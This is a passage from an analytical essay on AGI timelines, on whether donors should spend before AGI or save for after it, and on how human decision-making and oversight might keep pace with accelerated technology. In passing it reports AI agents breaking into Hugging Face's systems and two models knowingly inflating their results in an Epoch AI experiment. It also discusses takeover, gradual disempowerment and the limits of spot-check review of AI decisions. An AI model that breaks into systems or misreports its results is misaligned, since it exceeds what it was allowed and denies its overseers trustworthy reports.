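Preventing a takeover is therefore worth less if people would waste the future anyway. Both estimated how well things would go without a takeover by multiplying four probabilities: that the world avoids extreme concentration of power, that it avoids other catastrophes, that people with good enough values have influence, and that these people don't later go wrong in thinking about their values or in trading with people whose values differ. For 2027, Taylor's figures were 76%, 97%, 57% and 50%, which give 0.21 on a scale where 0 is a future after AI takeover and 1 is the best achievable future.

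| AI research fully automated by the end of | Value without takeover (Taylor) | Value without takeover (MacAskill) | Chance that the US, not China, wins the race to AGI (MacAskill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 | 95% |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 | 80% |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 | 50% |

MacAskill and Taylor both rate the 2035 scenario highest. In the 2027 scenario, very fast progress would make it easier for one company or government to seize power. By 2045, China would have a better chance of leading, and they think extreme concentration of power is more likely there. On MacAskill's figures, someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should focus on the 2027 scenario instead only if they could reduce the risk in that scenario by more than about 1.5 points. On Taylor's figures, the threshold is about 1.3 points.

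MacAskill and Taylor think that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well pass that test, so they should probably plan for the near end of a range of two to ten years. Donors should plan for the far end, because new projects can't make good use of tens of billions of dollars at short notice. People who want to improve the future beyond preventing a takeover should tentatively plan for more than ten years, because takeover is less likely in those scenarios and their work is therefore less likely to be wasted.

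Longer scenarios also leave more time to find people. The note cites an estimate by Todd that the number of effective altruists (members of a movement that includes many longtermists) grew by 10–20% a year from 2015 to 2020. If that growth continued from the end of 2026, there would be at most 1.2 times as many by the end of 2027, two to five times as many by 2035 and six to 32 times as many by 2045.

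The estimates of value are guesses, and the two sets differ almost fivefold for 2027, mainly because MacAskill gives good enough values only a 16% chance. Taylor's four factors for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not the 0.14 in the table, and correcting this would reduce the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to 75%. The note says its authors might have rated the shortest scenario highest on a different day. The formulas are more useful than the numbers and are enough to show that different kinds of work can have different best dates even if every hinge falls in the same short period.

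One reader of the Effective Altruism Forum version, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, agreed that the longer scenarios receive too little attention. The commenter who disagreed with Ord made the best case for the other side, arguing that plans for the near future are easier to get right because less will have changed. The commenter also argued that work aimed at an early date usually stays useful if AGI comes late, but work aimed at a late date is worth much less if AGI comes early.

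That argument works well for research, since a team that forms to prepare for 2028 will probably still exist in 2035. It is weaker for the slow projects that MacAskill and Taylor mention, such as building an AI safety community in China or supporting politicians early in their careers, because someone who always prepared for the earliest date would never start them.

Students face the same choice about their education. *Timelines to what?* argues against taking a master's degree if it means missing the years when most is at stake, because it is better to "show up to the fire immediately with a less powerful hose". Its author recalls MacAskill suggesting that people forecast "the crucial year", but suspects that the important decisions could take longer than a year. If so, a student who graduates in the second year would miss some of the decisions but be better prepared for the rest.

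Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, recommends that people specialise in different timelines even if they agree about the probabilities. Staff at leading AI companies should concentrate on very early dates, and high-school students on later ones. A sixteen-year-old can do very little about AGI by the end of 2027, but will be about 25 at the end of 2035 and could by then be advising a minister.

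## Should donors spend before AGI or save for the period after it?

Money is the clearest test of whether acting now and saving for later still differ when history speeds up, because donors can actually save it. But ordinary returns hardly matter over a few years. A foundation earning 5% a year gains 16% in three years, and a 14% fall in the good each dollar does would cancel that gain. Saving over such a short period makes sense only if returns are extraordinary or giving opportunities get much better.

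### Why large donors might wait

In a July 2026 Forethought podcast episode, MacAskill and Davidson argued that large donors should expect both to spend before AGI and to save for the period after it. They presented the argument as early-stage research. They think philanthropists who take transformative AI seriously should expect their investments to grow perhaps 10 to 100 times, and that market prices don't yet seem to reflect this. Over three years, a tenfold gain would require annual returns of about 115%, and a hundredfold gain about 360%.

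They also think donors should not treat AGI as a deadline, and should hold back the larger part of their money until the intelligence explosion is under way. This is more plausible if industry and institutions take years to change after AGI, because donors would still have decisions to influence.

The main reason to expect better giving opportunities after AGI is AI labour. A charity that wants to grow today must find and train people, so doubling its budget rarely doubles its work. If AI could fully replace skilled staff, a foundation could rent as many copies as it could afford and choose what they worked on. MacAskill and Davidson call this use of AI researchers "differential intellectual development". They suggest using it for biodefence, information security and interpretability (the study of how AI systems work internally), as well as neglected armchair subjects such as population ethics.

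This labour could also become very cheap. If running costs kept falling tenfold a year, as they were in 2025, after three years a dollar would buy 1,000 times as much of the same AI labour, a bigger gain than any investment return they suggest. But everyone else could buy it at the same price, so a lot of the research would happen without the donor's money.

For a while, though, there could be what they call "crazy philanthropic bargains" for people who adapt faster than large institutions. Existing rules might also fit the faster pace badly. If technology moved ten times as fast, for example, a twenty-year patent would cover two hundred years' worth of progress. A donor might pay AI researchers to design a drug and then give the design away while companies and governments were still budgeting for research at the old prices.

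MacAskill and Davidson have doubts about saving. New donors might crowd out the saved money, and a sudden flood of funding could attract grifters or distort a field. A richer world might also have fewer good uses for charity. MacAskill's most serious worry is that people may only learn to give well on a large scale through a series of real-world lessons, which no amount of thinking can speed up. For example, a foundation might need a year to see how its grants turned out before it can design better ones. If it starts in 2027, it can finish three rounds before 2030. If it starts in 2030, it still has to wait a year for its first results, even with ten times the money and thousands of AI advisers.

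### Manifund's reply

*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026) reports that MacAskill estimated, in a draft shared by Forethought, that a large donor might want to give away 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund, an organisation that funds charitable projects, thinks the figure should be more like 30–50%.

For a donor with $30 billion, 5% is $1.5 billion, or about $440 million a year from August 2026. This fits MacAskill's remark that the good opportunities available now might absorb hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Manifund's range would mean $2.6–4.4 billion a year. Alexander Berger's figures in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* imply that his organisation, the large funder Coefficient Giving, operated on a scale of about $0.8 billion in 2025. To follow Manifund's range, the donor would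 have to spend at three to five times that rate almost immediately.

A donor who saves still faces the problem of scale. If the $30 billion grew tenfold, the donor would have $300 billion to spend during the intelligence explosion, about half of what Americans now give to charity in a year. Carol N doubts that people can quickly go from giving away small amounts to huge ones.

Manifund's main argument is that many future donors already hold shares in AI companies, so their wealth will grow along with the patient donor's. Suppose someone can give $1 billion this year and supply half of all philanthropic funding. If they wait until their investment has grown tenfold, they will have $10 billion. But another $100 billion a year has yet to become available, and if that has also grown tenfold, the donor's $10 billion will be only about 1% of a $1 trillion pool.

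The donor's share falls from half to 1% because new donors arrive, not because of the higher return. If the only other funding were the $1 billion that people already give, and it grew at the same rate, the donor would still supply half. If the good done rises with the logarithm of total funding (each doubling adds the same amount), giving now adds ln(2), or about 0.69, while waiting adds ln(1.01), or about 0.01. The later period would have to be about 70 times as influential to make waiting better.

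The size of this new pool is very uncertain. Berger puts the philanthropic assets linked to the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors at perhaps $400 billion and thinks spending 10% a year, or $40 billion, is reasonable. Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist who took part in the same discussion, points out that after earlier waves of new wealth even rich people gave away only 1–1.5% a year. At 1%, the $400 billion would supply just $4 billion a year. If that amount grew tenfold, the donor's $10 billion would be a fifth of the total, and waiting would be justified if the later period were only about three times as influential. Manifund's argument is therefore very strong if the new donors give generously and quickly, but fairly ordinary otherwise.

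Manifund also argues that organisations need calendar time to work out what to do and to earn trust internally and externally. For example, Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the AI safety group Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. It was one of two groups OpenAI brought in after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A donor who had saved everything until that incident could have offered investigators more money, but could not have created an experienced team in time. One commenter on Carol N's post mentions physical projects with similar delays, such as growing crops in simulated nuclear-winter conditions and building pilot factories.

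MacAskill agrees with part of this. He distinguishes between ordinary donations, investment, and spending now so that a donor can give more effectively at the decisive time. He thinks the third will often look best. Carol N replies that such spending is quite similar to ordinary giving, because most grants help organisations grow and teach donors something. They then disagree largely about how much money these grants can absorb. A donor can learn a lot from a hundred small grants, so the need to learn does not by itself justify spending 30% of a fortune.

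Manifund suggests elections as a larger opportunity. It expects spending on the 2026 US election to reach $20 billion, and it thinks having wise leaders in office during an intelligence explosion would be extremely valuable. The spending total shows that politics can absorb a lot of money, but it doesn't measure how much good another billion would do. Manifund is also not a neutral party, since it suggests giving $100 million to its own grant-making programme.

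### A model with two periods

A simple model shows what the two recommendations would imply. It has one donor and only two periods, before and after the end of 2029, so it is an illustration. The donor spends a share x of their money in the first period and invests the rest, which grows by a factor of R. Let a be the influentialness of the first period and b that of the second. If value rises with the logarithm of spending, the total good is

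a × ln(x) + b × ln(R × (1 − x))

The second term equals b × ln(R) + b × ln(1 − x). The part with R in it stays the same however the donor divides the money, so it has no effect on the best choice, which is

x = a / (a + b)

If value is logarithmic, a donor should therefore spend 5% now if the later period is 19 times as influential as the present, and 50% if the two are equal. These shares are the same whether the investment grows by 16% or a hundredfold. Cheap AI labour doesn't change them either, since it also multiplies what the saved money can buy. Two of MacAskill and Davidson's most striking arguments therefore give donors no reason to save a larger share. MacAskill and Davidson would instead have to show that the later decisions themselves offer far more influence.

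The answer changes if extra spending loses value more slowly. Suppose the good done rises with the square root of spending, so that four times the money does twice as much good. The best share is then

x = 1 / (1 + R × (b/a)²)

If the periods before and after AGI are equally influential and saved money grows tenfold, the donor should spend 1/11 of the money now, or about 9%. If it grows a hundredfold, the share falls to about 1%. With the 16% growth of an ordinary investment, the share is 46%, so the donor splits the money almost evenly between the two periods.

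The next table gives the influentialness of the later period, relative to the present, that would justify each rate of spending.

| Share spent before 2030 | Logarithmic value, any return | Square-root value, tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (MacAskill's estimate) | 19 | 1.4 |
| 30% (low end of Manifund's range) | 2.3 | 0.48 |
| 50% (high end of Manifund's range) | 1 | 0.32 |

MacAskill's 5% looks extreme if value grows with the logarithm of spending, but moderate if it grows with the square root. Manifund's range is the reverse, and under the square-root assumption it requires the present to be two to three times as influential as the later period.

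High returns can be a reason to spend more now. Suppose additional spending loses value faster than under a logarithmic function, for example because value equals −1 divided by spending. A donor who expects both periods to be equally influential and savings to grow tenfold should then spend 76% now. The remaining 24% will grow to more than twice the original fortune, so there is little need to save more.

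It isn't obvious how quickly the returns to extra spending diminish. Today's shortage of skilled staff suggests that they diminish quickly. AI labour might slow this later, because a foundation could keep buying useful work long after it would have run out of people to hire. This is probably the best argument for waiting, but it depends on AI having good judgement as well as engineering skill.

The model also leaves out what other donors give. Suppose all the donors who care about a problem have $400 billion between them and should together spend 5% of it, or $20 billion, before 2030. If most of the money is in shares that its owners can't sell yet, and one donor holds the only $20 billion available, that donor should spend all of it. An individual can therefore accept MacAskill's estimate for the whole field and still spend much more than 5% of their own money before 2030. *Open questions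 in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) notes that Anthropic has now listed its shares, which already weakens this reason for giving faster.

MacAskill and Davidson concede that the argument for waiting is much weaker for small donors, presumably because the best current projects have room for all of a $10,000 donation. The software engineer Jeff Kaufman argued in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) that donations would go much further in the next few months than in a few years, although Anthropic could fail or its staff could prefer other causes. In an essay on the EA Forum Podcast, Kaufman says that he and his wife had given half of their income since 2014 and drew on their savings to give 81% in 2025. *we need unhobbled donors* predicts that the new money will arrive slowly and unevenly, and calls for individuals to start neglected projects that the largest funders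 won't support. Some grantmakers have responded by spending more this year so that their spending will rise less abruptly later, according to *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*.

### What earlier models found

Economists and longtermists had worked on this question well before 2026. In Trammell's framework, a patient donor weighs growing resources against the chance that money will do less good later. With many periods and logarithmic value, the investment return again cancels out. If opportunities neither improve nor worsen, the donor should spend a share of the remaining money each year equal to the yearly chance that it becomes useless. Spending 5% by the end of 2029 corresponds to a risk of about 1.5% a year, and Manifund's 30–50% to roughly 10–18% a year. MacAskill could believe the risk is much higher than 1.5% if he also expected opportunities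 to improve, since better opportunities later are a reason to save.

Michael Dickens's *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* models a group of donors who decide once a decade how much of their capital to spend on AI safety research and how much to invest. The donors don't know when AGI will arrive or how much research it will take to make it safe. If enough research has been done by the time AGI arrives, they can enjoy whatever capital they have left; otherwise, everyone dies.

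Dickens found that shorter timelines call for faster spending, though the increase is smaller than one might expect. Spending peaks at 3% of capital a year if the median date for AGI is around 2050, while the donors should spend 5% a year for the first decade if the median is ten years away. At 5% a year, they would spend about 16% of their money between August 2026 and the end of 2029, which is more than MacAskill recommends and about half of Manifund's minimum.

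This result depends heavily on what money can do after AGI. An earlier draft of Dickens's model gave no value to leftover capital, and in that version the best plan was to spend much more each decade, in some cases everything at once. Dickens also assumed that money turns into research instantly and at any scale. That leaves out the calendar time Manifund worries about, so the 5% is probably too low if organisations need years to grow.

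A commenter asked Dickens what would happen if skilled people were the scarce resource instead. If capacity-building returns 20% a year, the median date for AGI is 2050, and only 1% of the necessary labour exists so far, the best strategy in the model is to do only capacity-building until 2050. Here, spending on training researchers counts as investment. Mogensen found this ambiguity in MacAskill's original distinction, and it explains how Manifund can call a grant to a young organisation urgent while MacAskill calls much the same grant preparation.

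A more recent model supports early spending on safety, although it covers computing power, not donations. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, research into more capable AI, and safety research. Safety knowledge accumulates and lowers the danger at later stages, so it makes sense to take more computing power from customers early on. This cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in the baseline case, or from 25% to 14% under a more optimistic starting assumption. Donors who fund safety research have a similar reason to spend early, since results that arrive at the end of an intelligence explosion can't protect anyone at its start. This reasoning doesn't apply to money for later decisions, such as how to divide up space.

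### Would the money still be there?

A donor who waits in order to give more after AGI must first earn a high return. Suppose an investment pays 100 times its price if there is an intelligence explosion and nothing otherwise. Its price implies a 1% chance of an explosion. An investor who correctly puts the chance at 10% can expect a tenfold return on average, but still has a 90% chance of losing everything. Shares in AI companies are less extreme, but a donor who counts on a tenfold return still has to know better than the market. One reader on Manifund's site remarked that anyone who could easily beat the market should start a competitor to the trading firm Jane Street.

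Donors who save by investing in AI may be right about the technology and still miss a later boom if they have to sell during a slump. *nightsky81's Shortform* (nightsky81, 2026) cites a July 2026 CNBC report that Situational Awareness, an AI-focused fund run by Leopold Aschenbrenner, had to sell its public shares to the investment firm Citadel after heavy losses.

In his questions on grantmaking, Chen asked how likely leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One respondent got an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude but would have guessed higher. A 10% chance of an 80% loss lowers a holding's expected value by only 8%, which is small compared with a tenfold gain. But the same crash would hit most of the field's funders at once. Stan points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations. Another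 of Chen's respondents thought a crash might be fine, since funding would matter less if AI had slowed down. That is right for research aimed at an imminent AGI, but a crash could still destroy organisations that would take years to rebuild.

### Would it still buy anything?

Mowshowitz thinks the case for waiting is "bonkers". In a passage that a commenter quotes under Carol N's post, he argues that by the time the money has grown, either people will be dead or have lost control, or things will be going well, funding will be plentiful and the best opportunities will be gone. He adds that investing in AI might speed up the problem the donor wants to solve.

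The two-period model can include this risk. Let p be the chance that saved money still works, so that the influentialness of the later period becomes p × b. With square-root value, equal influentialness and tenfold growth, the donor spends 9% now if saved money is certain to work. This share rises to 29% if p is 50%, and to 53% if p is 30%. Someone who thinks money will probably be useless after AGI would therefore spend a share within or above Manifund's range, even with returns that would otherwise favour saving.

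Carol N thinks part of the dispute comes from different views about the value of futures in which people survive. MacAskill believes such futures vary enormously in value, and that steering towards the best of them therefore matters more than preventing extinction. A donor who agrees will put less weight on the scenarios Mowshowitz fears and more on decisions that become clearer during the intelligence explosion. But if AI or a small group took control before those decisions were made, the savings would not help with either purpose.

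Tristan Cook, who has also modelled when to spend on AI safety, thinks capital probably won't be useful after AGI. In a discussion of *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (ScienceMon, 2025), Cook guessed that the most likely outcome is human disempowerment or extinction. Even in good outcomes, a superintelligence might act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, and it is unclear how anyone's wealth would count. It might weigh everyone equally, whatever they owned.

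Less exotic governments could have a similar effect. As long as many people, companies or AI systems trade with one another, there will be prices and money will buy things. If one government or AI system planned the whole economy, a donor might own billions and still be unable to get any computing power. This could easily happen if a single AGI project came to govern the world. Donors who are confident that money will still buy things are therefore also assuming that power will stay fairly widely spread.

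A government could also take the saved money. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Ho, 2026) classifies existing proposals for sharing capital with everyone after AGI. A tax would weaken the case for saving much less than outright confiscation would. If the state took half of a fortune that had grown tenfold, the donor would still have five times the original sum. If value grows with the square root of spending and both periods are equally influential, the tax would raise the share to spend now only from 9% to 17%. With logarithmic value, the share would not change.

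The choice also depends on whether donations will still be useful after AGI. Reich, a critic of large-scale philanthropy, told Asterisk's audience that if AGI brings abundance in 10 or 20 years, the case for spending now becomes much stronger, because fewer causes will need donations. Caleb Maresca, replying to ScienceMon, described a possible future in which AI replaces nearly all human labour, leaving billions without work or savings while owners of capital grow richer. Donations would then be very valuable. Animals might also still need help even if humans no longer did.

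Jackson Wagner, in the same discussion, thought this outcome was too specific to justify saving everything. He expects a transition in which AI rapidly changes the economy but ordinary people can still influence the future. Donors would know more by then about which problems matter, though everyone else would have noticed them too. MacAskill and Davidson aim at roughly this period. A donor who wants to use it has to sell investments and make very large grants at the right time, perhaps within a year or two. They miss most of the return if they sell too early, and their money may no longer make a difference if they wait too long.

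MacAskill suggests that donors could eventually leave the running of a foundation to aligned AI. Carol N replies that giving AI hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds rather like letting it take over. The objection is strongest for alignment, because donors would need to know that the AI was trustworthy before relying on its alignment research. It is weaker for something like vaccine research, where people can check the results.

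Donors' values may also change before they give. Someone who sets aside money for the public good at 30 might prefer to keep it at 40, especially once it has grown a hundredfold. MacAskill and Davidson suggest irrevocably handing the money to an independent foundation with a binding constitution. Strict rules would make it harder to use what people learn in the meantime, which is one of the main reasons for waiting, but loosening them would let the trustees' values drift.

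Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), an October episode with MacAskill and Mia Taylor, goes further and suggests that wealthy donors consider letting others direct much of their giving. Reich recommends something similar for more ordinary reasons. In his experience, rich people in Silicon Valley want to give effectively, spend everything in their lifetimes and avoid employing a large staff, but can usually manage only two of the three. They can do all three by giving through an organisation such as Coefficient Giving.

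Reich also warns about donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors their full tax benefit at once but set no deadline for paying the money out. Berger is less worried because he thinks these funds pay out about 20% a year on average. Reich replies that some donors leave their money there for a lifetime despite that average. If AGI arrives sooner than such donors expect, they could miss the whole period after it without having decided to save for it.

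## Would unaided humans still take part in the decisions?

People who save money for the decisions that follow AGI, or who hope to learn from the early turning points in time for the late ones, assume that humans will still be making those decisions.

Taking part can mean several things. Suppose a country has to decide whether digital minds may vote. Its people could have any of five roles:

- They decide unaided. Members of parliament hear human witnesses, argue and vote, without advice or analysis from advanced AI.
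- They decide with AI advice. AI systems predict what each possible law would do, and the members choose.
- They approve AI proposals. An AI system writes the law, and the members accept or reject it.
- They set rules in advance. Parliament passed some general principles years earlier, and AI systems apply them to each new kind of mind.
- They have no part. AI systems settle the matter and people find out afterwards.

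Different people can have different roles at the same time. A president with excellent AI advice might make a decision that voters only approve. Asymmetric acceleration, in which technology runs ten or a hundred times faster while people deliberate at their old pace, would also affect each role differently.

### How long people take to decide

The best data on how long people need for a very large decision probably come from constitutions. Ginsburg, Elkins and Blount (2009), in *Does the Process of Constitution-Making Matter?*, took a random sample of 150 of the 806 national constitutions since 1789 and could date the beginning and end of the process for 148. The median process took 10 months. The mean was 16 months because a few cases took much longer, such as Myanmar's 2008 constitution, which took 17 years.

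The table compares these figures with the US Constitutional Convention and two later examples. The last two columns give the time people would have if they had to keep up with technology moving ten or a hundred times faster.

| Process | Actual time | A tenth | A hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Constitutional Convention, 1787 | 115 days | 12 days | 28 hours |
| National constitution, median | 10 months | 1 month | 3 days |
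| National constitution, average | 16 months | 7 weeks | 5 days |
| EU AI Act, proposal to entry into force | 3 years 3 months | 4 months | 12 days |
| Law of the Sea treaty, start of talks to signing | 9 years | 11 months | 33 days |
| Law of the Sea treaty, start of talks to entry into force | 21 years | 2 years | 11 weeks |

The delegates in Philadelphia worked quickly and behind closed doors, but they still needed 52 days to settle how large and small states would be represented in Congress. At ten times the pace, they would have had about five days. Ratification by the ninth state, which brought the Constitution into force, took another nine months, so the convention's 115 days made up less than a third of the whole process.

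Technology changed while legislators were still debating the EU AI Act. When the European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, the text had no rules specifically for general-purpose AI models. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later, and legislators had to add such rules to a law they were halfway through negotiating. If technology had advanced ten times as fast, ChatGPT would have come out two months after the proposal. At a hundred times the speed, it would have come out six days after.

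The Law of the Sea talks are perhaps the closest precedent for dividing space, because they dealt partly with who could mine the deep seabed, which belonged to no country. The United States refused to sign the treaty in 1982, mainly because of its mining rules. The treaty came into force only in 1994, a few months after negotiators agreed to change those rules.

Some governments have been much quicker. A new Romanian cabinet announced on 12 February 1938 that it would appoint a commission to write a constitution. The text appeared on 21 February, Romanians voted on it on 24 February, and the king brought it into force on 27 February. Napoleon had his constitution of 1799 little more than a month after his coup, which is about how long a typical constitution would take if the process ran ten times faster. Ginsburg and colleagues offer the anecdotal observation that very short and very long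 processes both seem to happen in countries that aren't democracies. Their explanation for the short ones, that the public and civil society have no time to mobilise, is plausible.

Some of the time also goes into bargaining. Aydin-Cakir (2023), in *Duration of the constitution-making process as an indicator of post-constitutional political uncertainty*, treats the length of the process as a sign of how unsure the participants are about who will hold power afterwards. Egypt's assembly finished its 2012 constitution in about six months, after many secular and Christian members had walked out, and the army suspended it the following July. Tunisia's assembly took more than two years over its 2014 constitution and passed it almost unanimously. It lasted until the president began to set it aside in 2021. Two cases can't show that the extra time made the difference. But if groups that distrust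 one another need months to agree on terms they can all accept, faster drafting won't save much of that time.

A tenfold speed-up would leave unaided humans very little time, but a small group could perhaps still decide a single question it had already thought about. Unaided humans would have no real chance of keeping up with a hundredfold speed-up. They could still make decisions at their own pace, but only ones that can be delayed.

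### Why humans might drop out

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence over society little by little, even if AI never makes a single transformative advance and no AI system is openly hostile.

The argument starts from the fact that institutions need people. A government that lives off taxes on wages has a reason to keep its workers healthy and reasonably content, and a general has to worry about whether soldiers will obey. If AI does the same work better and more cheaply, these reasons weaken. Companies, ministries and armies that hand decisions to AI then outperform those that wait for a person to decide, and the slower ones have to copy them or shrink. Complexity also makes people rely more on AI. Once AI systems write most contracts and software, a person who wants to check one has to ask another AI system to explain it.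 People still have votes and property, but less and less to bargain with if anyone tries to take these away.

How gradual this would be depends on how fast everything else changes. Suppose firms that let AI decide grow 20% a year, while firms that require human approval grow 10%. If the first group starts with 1% of the market, it needs about 53 years to reach half. If all growth ran ten times faster, it would need a little over five years, and at a hundred times faster, about six months.

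*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume technological progress continues without interruption while people lose power. The objection is fair, because people who are losing their jobs and influence may strike, riot or vote for restrictions while they still can, and any of these could slow the technology down. But the objection is strongest when change happens at ordinary speed. Fifty-three years leaves room for a dozen general elections, while six months may not include any. The remedies that Kulveit and colleagues recommend, such as international coordination and comprehensive regulation, also take years to set up.

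A better reason for doubt is that there will be little pressure to delegate decisions to AI unless doing so is an advantage. While AI remains much worse at judgement than at engineering, a company that let it make all the strategic decisions would probably do badly. The pressure will be strong for decisions where AI has good judgement and weak for the rest. If AI develops good judgement about politics and values last, people could keep those decisions for some time after they have given up most others.

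### Decisions that wait for a signature

MacAskill and Moorhouse, by contrast, expect the speed of human brains and the schedules of institutions to keep limiting good decision-making, even when leaders have superintelligent advisers.

Law is one reason to expect that unaided humans would still take part. An AI system could draft a treaty in seconds, but the treaty would bind nobody until governments ratified it. Ginsburg and colleagues found that, since the early twentieth century, a growing share of constitutions have required voters to ratify the text. In their account of Japan's 1946 constitution, a small group of American officials wrote the basic form in a little over a week, but elections, debate in the legislature and the emperor's approval brought the total to eight months. Instant drafting by an AI system would have shortened the process by about 3%.

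This argument assumes that nothing important happens while everyone waits. During the Law of the Sea talks, the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries stopped waiting for a treaty and claimed control of fishing up to 200 miles from their coasts. Diplomats formally made the decision when the treaty later gave zones of that size legal standing, but by then little was left to decide.

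Whether humans still take part in a decision therefore depends largely on what happens if nobody acts. Digital minds cannot vote until a legislature lets them, so a parliament could spend five years on the question and still be the one to decide it. But someone could build a drone army in secret without a parliament's permission, and a launch towards another star might need the permission of only one government. Humans are a bottleneck at almost any speed for decisions that have to wait for a legislature. For decisions that someone can pre-empt, a tenfold speed-up already gives a large advantage to whoever doesn't wait.

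Even if humans stay in the process, there might be only a few of them. Time pressure favours presidents over assemblies, because a president can sign something in an afternoon and an assembly needs weeks. Ginsburg and colleagues sorted 411 constitutions by who had led the drafting and scored the texts on 21 possible powers of the legislature. Constitutions written by executives gave legislatures significantly less power than those written by assemblies or legislatures. This is only a correlation, and a dictator who has already sidelined parliament will write a constitution without consulting it. Still, if a hundredfold speed-up leaves time only for small groups to decide, we should expect rules that suit them.

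### Advisers who know more than the people they advise

AI advice is the obvious way for people to keep up, and it could even widen participation. Citizens sent 64,000 proposals to the assembly that wrote Brazil's constitution in 1987 and 1988. One person spending ten minutes on each would need about five years of full-time work to read them all. AI systems could read them overnight and show assembly members which ideas were popular and where people disagreed.

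A lot depends on who has the advisers. MacAskill and Moorhouse want many parties to have access to frontier AI, both within and across countries, and want data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain spread among democracies. They also recommend building and testing AI tools for advice and deal-making now, so that they are already widely used when an intelligence explosion begins. Otherwise, small delays in adoption would leave some parties far behind. Suppose procurement rules mean that a parliament gets each new AI adviser six months after the companies it regulates. If technological progress speeds up tenfold, that delay is equivalent to five years of progress at the old rate, and if it speeds up a hundredfold, to fifty years. The parliament's members may then get better advice from the companies than from their own AI.

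People also need to know how far to trust the advice. When two models knowingly inflated their results in Epoch AI's experiment, the researchers caught it because they could read the transcripts and check the results. A minister with two days to choose a policy on digital minds could not do either of those things.

Even with honest advice, it is hard to say what the human adds. Suppose the official from the earlier example, who chooses correctly between two options 60% of the time, has an AI adviser that is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree in 44% of cases, and the AI will be right in 73% of those. If the official always follows her own opinion, she is right 60% of the time. If she tosses a coin whenever they disagree, she is right 70% of the time, and if she always defers to the AI, 80%. To do better than the AI alone, she must be right more than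 half of the times she overrules it, which requires some ability to tell when it is wrong.

An official who can't do that will find it hard to justify her own judgement, especially if a rival country's officials have stopped using theirs. People could gradually go from taking advice to approving whatever the adviser proposes, without anybody deciding to make that change.

The calculation assumes that decisions have a right answer, though. Whether a family should be able to own a star system forever depends largely on what people value, so even perfect predictions of the consequences could not settle it. People with AI advice may keep contributing to such value judgements for longer than to other parts of decision-making. At a tenfold speed-up, a parliament could leave the forecasts to AI and spend its few weeks arguing about aims. At a hundredfold speed-up, it would have only a few days,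 enough time to choose between summaries prepared by AI but not to find out what they left out.

### When approval is a formality

In 1938, Romanians had three days to consider their new constitution before voting on it aloud under a state of siege. At a hundredfold speed-up, the entire process of making a typical constitution would also take three days. Romanians legally approved the text, but nobody would say they controlled it.

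A reasonable test of control is whether the people approving a proposal would have rejected a bad one. The American states pass this test fairly well. They argued about the Constitution for months, several asked for amendments when they ratified it, and the Bill of Rights followed.

If approvers can judge for themselves, a veto is valuable even when they are right less often than the AI. Suppose the official and her AI adviser act only when they agree. They then do the wrong thing in 8% of cases, compared with 20% when the AI acts alone, but they do nothing in 44% of cases. This trade-off could be very good for a decision that nobody can reverse, such as a permanent division of space, but it would be terrible for a response to a cyberattack.

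But the 8% depends on their mistakes being independent. If the official knows only what the AI has told her about the matter, she will tend to be wrong whenever it is. In the worst case, her veto prevents none of its mistakes.

There may also be too many decisions for people to approve. Suppose AI systems make 1,000 decisions a day and an office of human reviewers can check 20 at random. If a tenth of the decisions are bad, the reviewers have an 88% chance of finding at least one on the first day. If only one is bad, the chance is 2%. Spot checks are therefore good at finding common faults, but would probably miss a single decision that fixes something forever. To catch that decision, somebody has to pick it out beforehand. At a tenfold speed-up, people might manage this by listing the few subjects on which AI must always ask them. At a hundredfold speed-up, they would probably depend on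 AI to recognise new kinds of irreversible decision.

People who can only approve or reject a proposal can have little control over it, even if they understand it perfectly. Ginsburg and colleagues make this point about referendums, in which people vote on a whole package. They also expect people involved early to have more influence than those who later react to a finished text.

In a simple model, every possible law sits on a scale from 0 to 100, and voters prefer laws closer to 50. If they reject a proposal, the existing law stays. They will accept anything between 40 and 60 if the existing law is at 40, and anything between 10 and 90 if it is at 10. Whoever writes the proposal can therefore pass a law much further from what voters want when the existing law is bad. Fast change makes existing law worse, because rules that suited last year's technology no longer fit, so a yes-or-no vote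 gives voters less power as change speeds up.

Offering voters a choice of texts would help. In 1978 Ecuador's military government held a referendum in which people chose between a new constitution and the one from 1945. AI could make drafting a constitution easy enough for every political party to present its own, although voters would then need time to compare them.

### Rules that people write in advance

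Setting rules beforehand is the role that depends least on human speed, because people have done their part before a decision comes up. A parliament could spend three years on principles for treating digital minds, and AI systems could then apply them within seconds for as long as the principles still made sense.

Rules written in advance can quickly go out of date when change speeds up. If change is ten times faster, rules that a parliament writes one year ahead have to cope with ten years' worth of it, and at a hundred times faster, a hundred years' worth. The first draft of the EU AI Act did not cover general-purpose models, and that gap showed after much less than ten years of change. General principles last longer than detailed rules, but they leave more to whoever interprets them. If a law says only that AI systems must treat digital minds "fairly", the systems that decide what is fair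 are making most of the decision.

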